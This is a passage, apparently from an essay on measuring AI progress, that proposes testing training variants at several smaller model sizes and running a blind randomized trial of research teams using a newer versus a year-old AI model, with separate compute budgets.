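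Such experiments are expensive at full size, and the results from small models may not hold for larger ones. A sensible compromise is to run all four versions at several smaller sizes and check whether the differences between them grow, shrink or stay the same. If the differences change steadily with size, an estimate for the largest models is more believable.

AI assistance in research calls for a different experiment because it affects the model only indirectly, through the researchers. A company could randomly assign comparable research projects to teams allowed to use its newest model and teams limited to one from a year earlier, then have people who don't know which teams had which model judge the results. The projects would have to run for months, since an experiment lasting a few days would mostly measure coding speed. Teams would also need separate computing budgets. Otherwise, the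 faster teams could take chips that the slower ones were waiting for, and the experiment would overstate how much AI speeds up the company as a whole.
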